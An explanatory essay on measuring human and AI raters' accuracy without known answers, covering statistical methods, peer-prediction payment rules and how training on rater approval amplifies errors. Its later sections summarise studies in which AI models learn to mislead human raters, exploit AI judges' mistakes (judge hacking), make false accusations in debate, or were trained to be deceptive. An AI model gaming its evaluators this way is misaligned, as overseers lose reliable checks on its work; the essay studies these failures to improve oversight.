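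Forced choice can also make a good AI judge look bad. An AI judge might agree with people about which answers are reasonable but choose "yes" whenever it is undecided, while people in the same position usually choose "no". It will then appear to disagree with them about comment A. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity. The judge they selected using the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

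When a question may have more than one reasonable answer, testers can let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A tester can then count a rater as wrong only for choosing a verdict that careful raters would rule out, and exclude items with several acceptable verdicts from calibration tests. Before doing so, the tester should check that the question has more than one right answer. If two engineers disagree about whether a bank program loses data, they should run it to find out.

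## Estimating raters' accuracy when no answers are known

When nobody can run the program, the pattern of agreement among raters can still show how accurate each one is, if their mistakes are unrelated. Accurate raters often agree because they tend to give the same right answers, while a careless rater agrees less with everyone. Agreement rates among three raters are enough to calculate each one's accuracy.

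### Three raters

Dora, Emil and Farah each judge the same programs as sound or faulty. Assume each is as likely to misjudge a sound program as a faulty one, and that their mistakes are independent, so Dora getting a program wrong doesn't change the chance that Emil did too.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

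The formula becomes simpler if each rater's accuracy is rewritten as q = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. For Dora and Emil, for example,

2 × agreement − 1 = q_D × q_E

Suppose Dora and Emil agree on 74% of the programs, Dora and Farah on 66%, and Emil and Farah on 62%. This gives three equations with three unknowns:

- q_D × q_E = 0.48
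- q_D × q_F = 0.32
- q_E × q_F = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q_D² = 0.64, so q_D = 0.8, q_E = 0.6 and q_F = 0.4. Without using any correct answers, we can therefore work out that Dora is right 90% of the time, Emil 80% and Farah 70%.

The equations have another solution, in which all three values of q are negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Raters with these accuracies agree with each other as often as raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the tester has to rule out this solution by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

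The estimates also need a lot of data. With 200 programs, the margin of error on Dora's accuracy is about 11 percentage points. An answer key for the same 200 programs would reduce it to about 4.

### When all three make the same mistake

Now suppose the three raters learned from the same outdated manual, which leads them all to the same wrong verdict on a fifth of the programs, half of them sound and half faulty. On the rest, they are as accurate as before and their mistakes are independent. The pairs' agreement rates rise to 79%, 73% and 70%, and the method treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

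| | Dora | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method's estimate | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| True accuracy if the manual is wrong about that fifth | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| True accuracy if the manual is right about it | 92% | 84% | 76% |

In the last row, the manual leads all three raters to the right verdict on that fifth. Every combination of verdicts then occurs exactly as often as when the manual is wrong, so no formula that uses only the verdicts can distinguish the two cases, however many programs the raters judge.

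The method can also attribute errors to the wrong rater if only some of the raters share their mistakes. Suppose all three are right 80% of the time, but Dora and Emil always give identical verdicts while Farah errs independently. The method will estimate that Dora and Emil are right 100% of the time and Farah 68%. Walter and Irwig (1988) warned of this problem in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of such methods in medicine. They expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, which would make those clinicians look too accurate and could make an independent colleague look less skilled.

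### Different errors on good and bad outputs

Few raters err equally often on good and bad outputs. The standard method for handling this comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. For pass or fail verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional answers, to estimate how often that rater passes bad outputs and fails good ones. Estimate the share of good outputs too.
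3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each output is good. A pass from a rater who rarely passes bad outputs raises it more than a pass from a lenient one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. An output with a 70% probability of being good now counts as 0.7 of a good output and 0.3 of a bad one.

Dawid and Skene call expectation–maximisation (EM) "slow but sure". They tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery, made on a four-point scale. When there are more than two possible verdicts, the method estimates a table for each rater showing how often they give each verdict for each true answer. Toloka, a data-labelling company, documents a ready-made version in its Crowd-Kit software.

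Three raters are again the minimum, as Walter and Irwig show by counting. Each rater has two unknown error rates, and the share of good outputs is also unknown, so with three raters there are seven unknowns. Three raters can produce eight combinations of verdicts. The frequencies of these must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent facts, which is just enough. With two raters, there are five unknowns and only three facts.

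Walter and Irwig's main example involves 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers examined their chest X-rays for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men called positive | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Affected men missed | 24% | 36% | 25% |
| Affected men missed, if the majority is always right | 15% | 25% | 16% |

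The method estimates that 5.4% of the men had thickening. Its estimates also show that a majority vote can waste information. If only one reader called a man's X-ray positive, the vote would treat him as healthy, but his chance of being affected was about 27% if that reader was reader 1 and about 6% if it was reader 2.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cases reader 1 missed runs from about 2% to 45%, because only about 90 of the 1,692 men were affected. A developer would have the same problem if raters judged thousands of programs but few were faulty. Walter and Irwig also note that readers 1 and 3 may look more accurate than reader 2 because they made the same mistakes.

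### Two raters and two groups of outputs

A tester who has two raters instead of three can still estimate their error rates by using two groups of outputs. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for medical tests. If each test's error rates are the same in both groups, there are six unknowns: two error rates for each test, and the share of people in each group who have the disease. Each group supplies three facts, so there are as many facts as unknowns. The groups must differ in how common the disease is, or the second group adds no new information.

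Hui and Walter applied the method to the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. They could check these miss rates against 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, among whom the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

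This is a success against known answers, though it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. It is also slightly surprising, because Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

A developer could use programs from two AI models, one of which makes more mistakes. The estimates would depend on raters being equally accurate on both models' programs. If the better model's mistakes are harder to spot, raters will miss a larger share of them and the estimates will be wrong.

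### What the estimates depend on

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the data. The methods above need the following:

- enough verdicts, which means three independent raters per output, or two raters and two groups with different shares of good outputs
- a mix of good and bad outputs, which the raters treat differently, since raters who pass both equally often reveal nothing about how many are good
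- a reason to believe that the raters are right more often than wrong, to exclude the mirror-image solution
- mistakes that are independent among outputs with the same true verdict

A calculation that starts from the majority vote usually reaches the correct one of the two mirror-image solutions. This fails if most of the verdicts are wrong, and you can't detect that from the verdicts alone.

With four or more raters, a tester can partly check independence by comparing how often each combination of verdicts occurs with how often the model predicts it will. Walter and Irwig caution that this check may miss dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as raters who improve over time. A poor fit also can't show whether raters who gave the same verdict were all correct or all wrong.

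### Outputs of different difficulty

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for analysing exams, adds the difficulty of each item to the calculation. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the previous section used to adjust for severity. Here it predicts whether a rater is right instead of whether an output passes. The fullest common version is

chance of a correct verdict = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

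where θ is the rater's ability and β the item's difficulty. With α = 1 and c = 0, this is the Rasch model again, and a rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time. The item's discrimination, α, measures how sharply it separates able raters from less able ones, and c is the chance of being right by guessing.

Exam boards know the right answers when they fit item response models. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues tested how well the models work without those answers. They used six datasets of pictures, music, film reviews or pairs of sentences that ordinary annotators had labelled and that also had correct labels. They fitted each model twice, once with the correct labels and once without, and measured how closely the two sets of results correlated.

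Estimates of annotators' ability were almost the same both ways on five of the six datasets. The exception was CIFAR10N, a set of small photographs with only three labels each. Estimates of the items' difficulty were less consistent, those of their discrimination were worse, and the chance of guessing was the hardest to recover. These results give testers good reason to use such a model to rank raters, but also to be wary of using it to decide which outputs are hard.

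A high correlation means that the model put the raters in nearly the right order, with roughly the right gaps between them. The correlation would be just as high if the model overestimated every rater's accuracy by the same amount, so this result is less useful to a developer who needs to know whether the best rater is right 90% of the time or 70%.

Wullschleger and colleagues also used the models to infer the correct labels. An item response model did best on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. The majority vote was already right on 70% to 99% of items, so the models started from mostly correct answers and may do much worse on outputs that most raters misjudge. Wullschleger and colleagues add that annotators with valid minority views could get ability scores that are too low.

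### Models that allow for correlated errors

Repeated ratings by a single AI judge are an extreme case of shared error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven AI models decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times, under three prompts and on two sets of questions, which made 42 settings. People had already labelled the answers, so the estimates could be checked against their labels.

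The first model treated the ten verdicts as independent and underestimated the judge's errors in all 42 settings. The median shortfall was 31 percentage points on the total error rate, which is the share of bad answers accepted plus the share of good answers rejected. The judge usually gave the same verdict all ten times, and under the independence assumption this consistency counted as evidence of accuracy. The model's 95% intervals for the share of bad answers accepted never contained the true value.

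Zhang and Martinez then let each answer have its own chance of acceptance, so the judge could accept some bad answers nearly every time. This adds one unknown, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, and raises the minimum from three ratings per answer to five. On the set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the new intervals contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the independence model, so even with the better model, one can learn little from such ratings.

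It still fails when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, it underestimated errors by about 19 points. It also can't help when a judge accepts bad answers at least as often as good ones, which happened in seven settings where the judge had no reference answer.

Ignoring correlation sometimes does little harm. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations of two diagnostic tests whose errors are correlated because a third factor affects both. The bias was generally small even when that factor had a moderate effect, and a model with a term for the correlation worked well when the bias was larger. Human raters' errors are probably more correlated than those of these tests but less correlated than those of an AI judge that repeats itself, and the degree depends on how much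 training and how many habits the raters share.

### Rewarding honest verdicts

All of these methods take the verdicts as given, but payment can influence what raters report. If a developer pays raters for agreeing with the majority, someone who sees a fault that others will miss earns more by not reporting it. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to let raters earn more by reporting honestly, even when nobody knows the answers. It rewards a rater whose report helps predict what other raters will report.

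The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for a verdict and for a prediction of how many raters will give each verdict. The score for the verdict is

ln(actual share giving this verdict / average predicted share)

using a geometric average. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose half of all programs are faulty, and the faults are hard to see. If a program is faulty, 40% of raters notice. If it is sound, 10% think they see a fault anyway. All the raters know these figures. Someone who sees a fault concludes that the program is probably faulty and expects 34% of raters to say so. Someone who sees none expects 22%. For a faulty program, honest raters then score as follows:

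| Verdict | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40% | 26.2% | +0.42 |
| Sound | 60% | 73.0% | −0.20 |

Raters don't know which kind of program they have, so they have to consider both. A rater who sees a fault can expect an average of +0.17 for reporting it and −0.12 for calling the program sound. A rater who sees no fault can expect +0.02 for calling it sound and −0.33 for calling it faulty. Both do better on average by being honest, if they expect the others to be honest too.

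The same idea can improve a vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, this rule picks "faulty", although 60% of the raters said "sound". The paper shows that the rule gives the best answer under certain assumptions about voters, and it works even for a single question. According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included US state capitals, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. If majority voting got 20 questions in 100 wrong, a reduction of that size would leave about 16 wrong.

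Other versions don't require raters to predict anything. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a small language model as the predictor. It estimates the probability of one AI model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer, and the second model's score is the change in log probability. In the program example, the chance that Emil will say "faulty" is 25% beforehand and 34% after Dora says "faulty". If Emil then says "faulty", Dora scores ln(0.34 / 0.25) = 0.31. If he says "sound", she loses 0.13.

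Qiu and colleagues used this reward to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the predictor had about a sixtieth as many parameters. By contrast, AI judges that scored answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The result suggests that a weak overseer may be able to compare answers it could not judge directly.

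But these rules reward raters for reporting what they believe, and the belief may be false. Suppose the fault lies in a software library that nearly all raters wrongly consider safe. Only 10% of them report a fault, the same share as for a sound program, so the honest but wrong answer "sound" earns +0.16 and the correct answer "faulty" earns −0.83. A rater who knows about the library, and knows that the others don't, would earn more by reporting "sound".

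The mathematical guarantee has the same limit. In Qiu and colleagues' main theorem, honest participants are those who report their own answer, even if it's wrong. The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues show that this assumption isn't needed if the pool of participants and predictors is large and varied, but a varied pool corrects a misconception only if enough of its members don't share it. Raters can also predict each other's answers from something irrelevant, such as a shared preference for longer programs.

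### How much each vote should count

Once a developer has estimated raters' accuracy, better raters can have more say. If mistakes are independent, half of the outputs are good, and a rater is right with probability a on both kinds, the best weight for that rater's vote is

ln(a / (1 − a))

This gives a weight of 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. Step 3 of Dawid and Skene's method applies the same principle. Carro and colleagues weighted debate judges' votes by the judges' own confidence. The weights here depend on estimated accuracy instead, so overconfident raters don't get more weight by expressing more confidence.

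If one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, the best rater outweighs the other two together, by 2.94 to 1.69. Weighting then raises the group's accuracy from 89% under majority voting to 95%, the best rater's own accuracy. For Dora, Emil and Farah, weighting never changes the outcome, because Emil and Farah together narrowly outweigh Dora, by 2.23 to 2.20. But we can calculate from the weights that when those two outvote her, they have only a 51% chance of being right, so the program should go to someone else.

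A rater whose error rates differ for good and bad outputs needs two weights. In the X-ray example, reader 1 seldom called a healthy man positive but quite often missed thickening, so a positive from this reader counts 4.2 towards thickening, while a negative counts only 1.4 against it.

When raters share errors, the method greatly overestimates the accuracy of their combined verdict. When Dora, Emil and Farah have all learned from the outdated manual, the method's estimates imply that a unanimous verdict is right 99.5% of the time, but the true figure is 66%.

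### How many raters a group is worth

Correlated errors also reduce the value of adding raters. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on outputs with the same true answer, then n raters carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation this equals n, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Number of raters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
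|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Dooskin's 15 A/B test practitioners were worth about two independent experts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. Zhang and Martinez's AI judges were even more correlated on the balanced set, where ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez calculated that, for the most correlated judge under the benchmark's standard prompt, ten more verdicts would add less than 0.01 to that number.

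The formula helps a developer decide how to spend money on raters. Ten equally accurate raters whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Hiring 90 more of the same kind would raise that to 2.0. Hiring one equally accurate rater whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.8, as long as the developer gives that rater's judgments more weight than those of any one of the ten.

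Someone still has to measure ρ. Zhang and Martinez could do this because they had correct labels and could look at good and bad answers separately. Even a large effective number doesn't protect against a mistake that all the raters share.

### Checks that can expose shared error

Raters with different backgrounds are less likely to have learned the same mistakes. Suppose two biologists and two database engineers judge the same programs. The biologists agree with each other 90% of the time, and so do the engineers, but each biologist agrees with each engineer only 74% of the time. We can test whether their mistakes are independent by calculating 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair, as in the three-rater example. If all mistakes are independent, the biologists' value times the engineers' value should equal the product we get when we split the four raters into two mixed pairs. Here the products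 are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so the members of at least one group make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

A difference in accuracy alone would not produce this gap. If the biologists were right 95% of the time and the engineers 75%, both products would be about 0.20. But the test can't show which group is mistaken, or whether each group is right about different programs. The developer should look most closely at the programs the groups disagree on, though this won't reveal mistakes that both groups make.

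An expert can also review a sample of the outputs more slowly, preferably by a method the raters didn't use. An engineer who learned from the same manual as the raters may repeat their mistake if she only rereads the code, but probably won't if she runs the program on real records. The sample has to include randomly chosen outputs on which the raters were unanimous, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors they all share.

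An expert can detect a high error rate by checking a small sample of verdicts. With the outdated manual, about a third of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, so an expert who checks 20 of them will almost certainly find several mistakes. If only 2% were wrong, the expert would need to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

The expert's answers can also improve the estimates. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of good answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the judge was better than chance. The labels did not help the model identify which of the remaining answers were good. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, uses a small number of researchers' own labels to test whether annotators' mistakes depend on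 the true answer or on the content of the text. Methods that infer true labels often rely on assumptions that Nakamura calls "strong but untestable", but even a few trustworthy labels make one of them testable.

Some answers become known later without anyone having to review the output, such as when the bank program runs through its first leap year. The developer should save the raters' verdicts and the estimates of their accuracy before the result is known, then compare them with it. If Dora's estimated accuracy was 91% but she turns out to have been right 72% of the time, the developer should revise her estimate and also distrust the method's estimates for similar raters and programs. This comparison also requires testing some of the programs that the raters rejected.

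When no expert can review an output and no later event will show whether it was correct, a developer can only compare raters with different backgrounds. The comparison is most useful if the raters' training, tools and sources of information overlap as little as possible, and if the developer treats AI systems that learned from the same data as having the same background.

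## When outputs are optimised to win the rater's approval

Testers usually measure a rater's error rate on outputs that nobody has optimised to win that rater's approval. When developers train an AI system on the rater's verdicts, the system produces more of what the rater approves, including outputs approved by mistake. A rater who was wrong about 1% of outputs before training may be wrong about most of them afterwards, despite working just as carefully.

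### Why the error rate rises

The effect is easiest to see without any training. Suppose an AI system writes 100 answers to the same request, and the developer keeps the one that the rater scores highest. Each answer has a 1% chance of being bad but looking so good to the rater that it scores higher than any good answer. The chance that none of the 100 answers is like this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the developer keeps a bad answer the other 63% of the time.

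| Answers per request | Chance that the top-rated answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

With 100 answers per request, the risk stays below 5% only if fewer than about one answer in 2,000 is bad but top-rated. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check about 5,800 answers and find no bad ones that were top-rated.

A rater's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. A rater who accepts many bad answers but always scores good ones higher does little harm, because the developer rarely keeps the bad ones. Another rater may be right about nearly everything and still give top marks to one rare kind of bad answer, and the developer will then keep selecting answers of that kind.

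Training has a similar effect, but it changes the system itself. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the system close to its original behaviour. If training goes as far as the penalty allows, it multiplies the odds of a bad output against a good one by

e^((r_bad − r_good) / β)

where r_bad and r_good are the rewards for the two kinds of output and β is the strength of the penalty. Say 1% of outputs are bad and their reward is higher by 1, which means that raters prefer them 73% of the time. With β at 0.2, the odds of 1 to 99 grow by a factor of 148, and 60% of outputs are then bad. With β at 0.1, more than 99% are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies one such fault, uncritical agreement with the user, and gives conditions that connect raters' preferences to a tilt in the reward and then to a change in the model's behaviour.

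Only mistakes with a pattern grow in this way. If a rater clicks the wrong button at random on 1% of items, good outputs still earn a higher average reward than bad ones.

The biologist's cue, careful error reporting, worked on the reference programs because sound ones usually had it and faulty ones didn't. If a developer rewards a system for the biologist's approval, it may learn to put careful error reports into every program, which is easier than moving the data correctly. The biologist will then accept every program with 90% confidence, but will be right only 50% of the time if half of them are faulty. This is a worse form of the generality problem than usual, because the new programs differ from the old ones in the way that misleads this rater. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect the mistakes in AI-written safety research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least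 likely to catch.

### Raters before and after training

The best-known experiment on people is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished whether an output is correct, whether people rate it as correct, and what reward it earns in training. Reward model mistakes that people would notice at once are less dangerous, because people can reject the output. Wen and colleagues tested whether training would also produce outputs that mislead people.

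The researchers trained small language models on two tasks: answering a question about a long text and arguing for the answer, and writing a short program to solve a given problem. For the questions, they tried a general reward model, built from preferences on the Arena website, and a task-specific one, built from earlier verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests themselves.

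The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They rated outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice. The correct verdicts on answers came from people without time limits, and those on programs came from an average of 34 tests per program.

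| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs that raters approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

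Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so a developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, but the faulty programs often passed all of them. Most raters did worse after the model was trained, so the decline wasn't caused by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

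The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. In the question task, the reward model never received the text that the questions were about. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how they sounded. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

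Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, questions with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the whole text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, it did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers were more persuasive than before. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original figures greatly exaggerate its effect in ordinary training.

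Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check long texts either. In their paper, they don't mention the cuts and present the training as standard practice. Their experiment is better evidence about a narrower situation, in which the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer whose raters can't check what they rate is close to that situation, although a capable system would usually have the information that the system in the experiment lacked.

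*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its answers, far more than before. On a test set of shopping conversations, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These measure misleading language, though, and don't show how often evaluators believed something false.

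### Judge hacking

AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to measure their errors throughout training. Training can raise a judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, with an AI judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and it did not change during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct solutions at the start.

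The table gives results for the larger of the two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Judge, with its size in parameters | Wrong solutions accepted at first | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at first | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 54% | 91% | 61% | 44% |
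| Qwen, 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

Even the best of these judges came to accept more than twice as many wrong solutions. In one solution it accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The model's accuracy rose by about 5 points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead, so it could have improved with a better reward.

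Judges that were better at the start generally stayed better, so an early test is still useful for choosing between judges, but it doesn't show how much worse a judge will get. With the smaller model, a Llama judge and an OLMo judge of similar size accepted 28% and 27% of wrong solutions at the start and 76% and 89% at the end. These are very small models by current standards, and human raters may not deteriorate in the same way.

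Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern with much larger models at Google DeepMind. They rewarded a Gemini model for mathematics solutions that a weaker Gemini judge accepted. The reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether an answer was correct. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

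The researchers could see the peak because they had an answer key, which they used only for measurement. A developer without one sees only the rising reward and doesn't know when to stop optimising.

In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. This kept the judge's performance roughly stable and accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), and a model trained directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

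But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which persuaded the judge, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for opposing them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often made false accusations that the judge accepted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

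### When one side of a debate has a more persuasive style

Debate works with human judges only if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, even when the false side argues more persuasively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprits they knew. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by making them longer or adding technical language, and left the other side's unchanged. They rewrote the truthful side as often as the false one.

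Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates, four of which were unaltered. On average, the altered style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people judged each style to establish an effect for any one of them.

Even confident judges were often wrong. Of the 297 people who judged an altered debate, 86 gave one of the two highest confidence ratings, and fewer than half of those 86 were right. More confident judges were also somewhat more likely to choose the altered side. In Carro and colleagues' debates, by contrast, confident verdicts were right more often than other verdicts.

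One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues' judges had little good reason to be confident. The published figures imply that they were right only about 51% of the time even in the unaltered debates, where the style of argument can't explain the low accuracy. Confidence can track accuracy only if some judges can tell that they have better evidence than others. Before giving confident raters more weight, a developer therefore has to check that confidence tracks accuracy on the outputs in question. Otherwise, the extra weight may go to the raters most affected by a persuasive style.

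Experience didn't help either. People who said they had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. Those very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew little about them, though this difference is only just statistically significant.

Noticing the altered style made people warier but no more accurate. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Yet the two groups were right about equally often (52% and 51%), because the altered side was telling the truth half the time. Of those who read an unaltered debate, 49% reported bias that wasn't there. A warning to distrust persuasive writing may therefore make raters reject good outputs along with bad ones.

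Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each had the same order throughout. Accuracy varied from 29% to 72% between stories, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the easier ones.

These results show that style can influence human judges in a debate, but not that training would produce such styles, because the researchers instructed the AI debaters to use them. They also kept only altered debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, which probably made the effect larger than it would have been in a random selection of debates. Training could have a smaller effect. It could also have a larger one, because it can try far more variations and keep whatever works on the raters.

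### Errors in unknown places

If researchers can't remove raters' errors, they might be able to design oversight that still works when some answers are wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets out a formal version of this idea from the UK's AI Security Institute. In his model, a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones until a person can answer them. The assumption about people is that

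a person answers at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ incorrectly.

The distribution μ specifies how often each question comes up. If ε is 1%, a person is wrong about at most one question in 100 on average, but nobody knows which ones.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob pick a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ and, whenever the debate reaches one of them, replace the person's answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only if her argument survived every way of placing that many errors. An argument that depends on a single human answer would fail if Bob could replace that answer, but one that reaches the same conclusion by several separate routes might survive.

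Bob's set of questions would usually be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, each time a question comes up, whether Bob would overrule the answer. The researchers could draw questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't overrule too many answers. But the copy would have to work out a strategy for every part of the debate in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

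The protection depends on the choice of μ, which could describe the questions people normally encounter or those that trained debaters produce. Irving stresses that the two can be very different. Debaters may learn to ask questions that people would almost never encounter otherwise, and most of these could be among the 1% that people get wrong.

Suppose people's error rate on the questions they normally meet is ε. If a trained system produces no question more than k times as often as people normally meet it, their error rate on its questions is at most k × ε. If ε is 1% and k is 50, people could be wrong half the time. Choosing the best of 100 answers can similarly make a given kind of answer up to 100 times as common. In the earlier example, it made bad answers 63 times as common.

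Using the trained system's own questions as μ avoids this gap, and Irving points out that researchers can always observe these questions. But then they have to assume that people are right about 99% of the questions that training has produced, which is a much stronger assumption than that people are right about 99% of everyday questions.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving gave two replies:

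- Sometimes a team with more expertise and more time can give better answers. If researchers also know μ, which is hard, they can compare these answers with those of ordinary judges and learn something about ε.
- Researchers could choose ε by what it costs. They would raise it until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. Irving called this option not "amazing" but expected to need it for several safety settings.

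The first reply is sound for questions where more effort helps, but it misses mistakes that the team shares with the judges. The second doesn't measure people's errors. If a system stops being useful when ε goes above 2%, and people are actually wrong about 5% of the questions, the method will produce an ε that is too low, and its guarantee won't apply.

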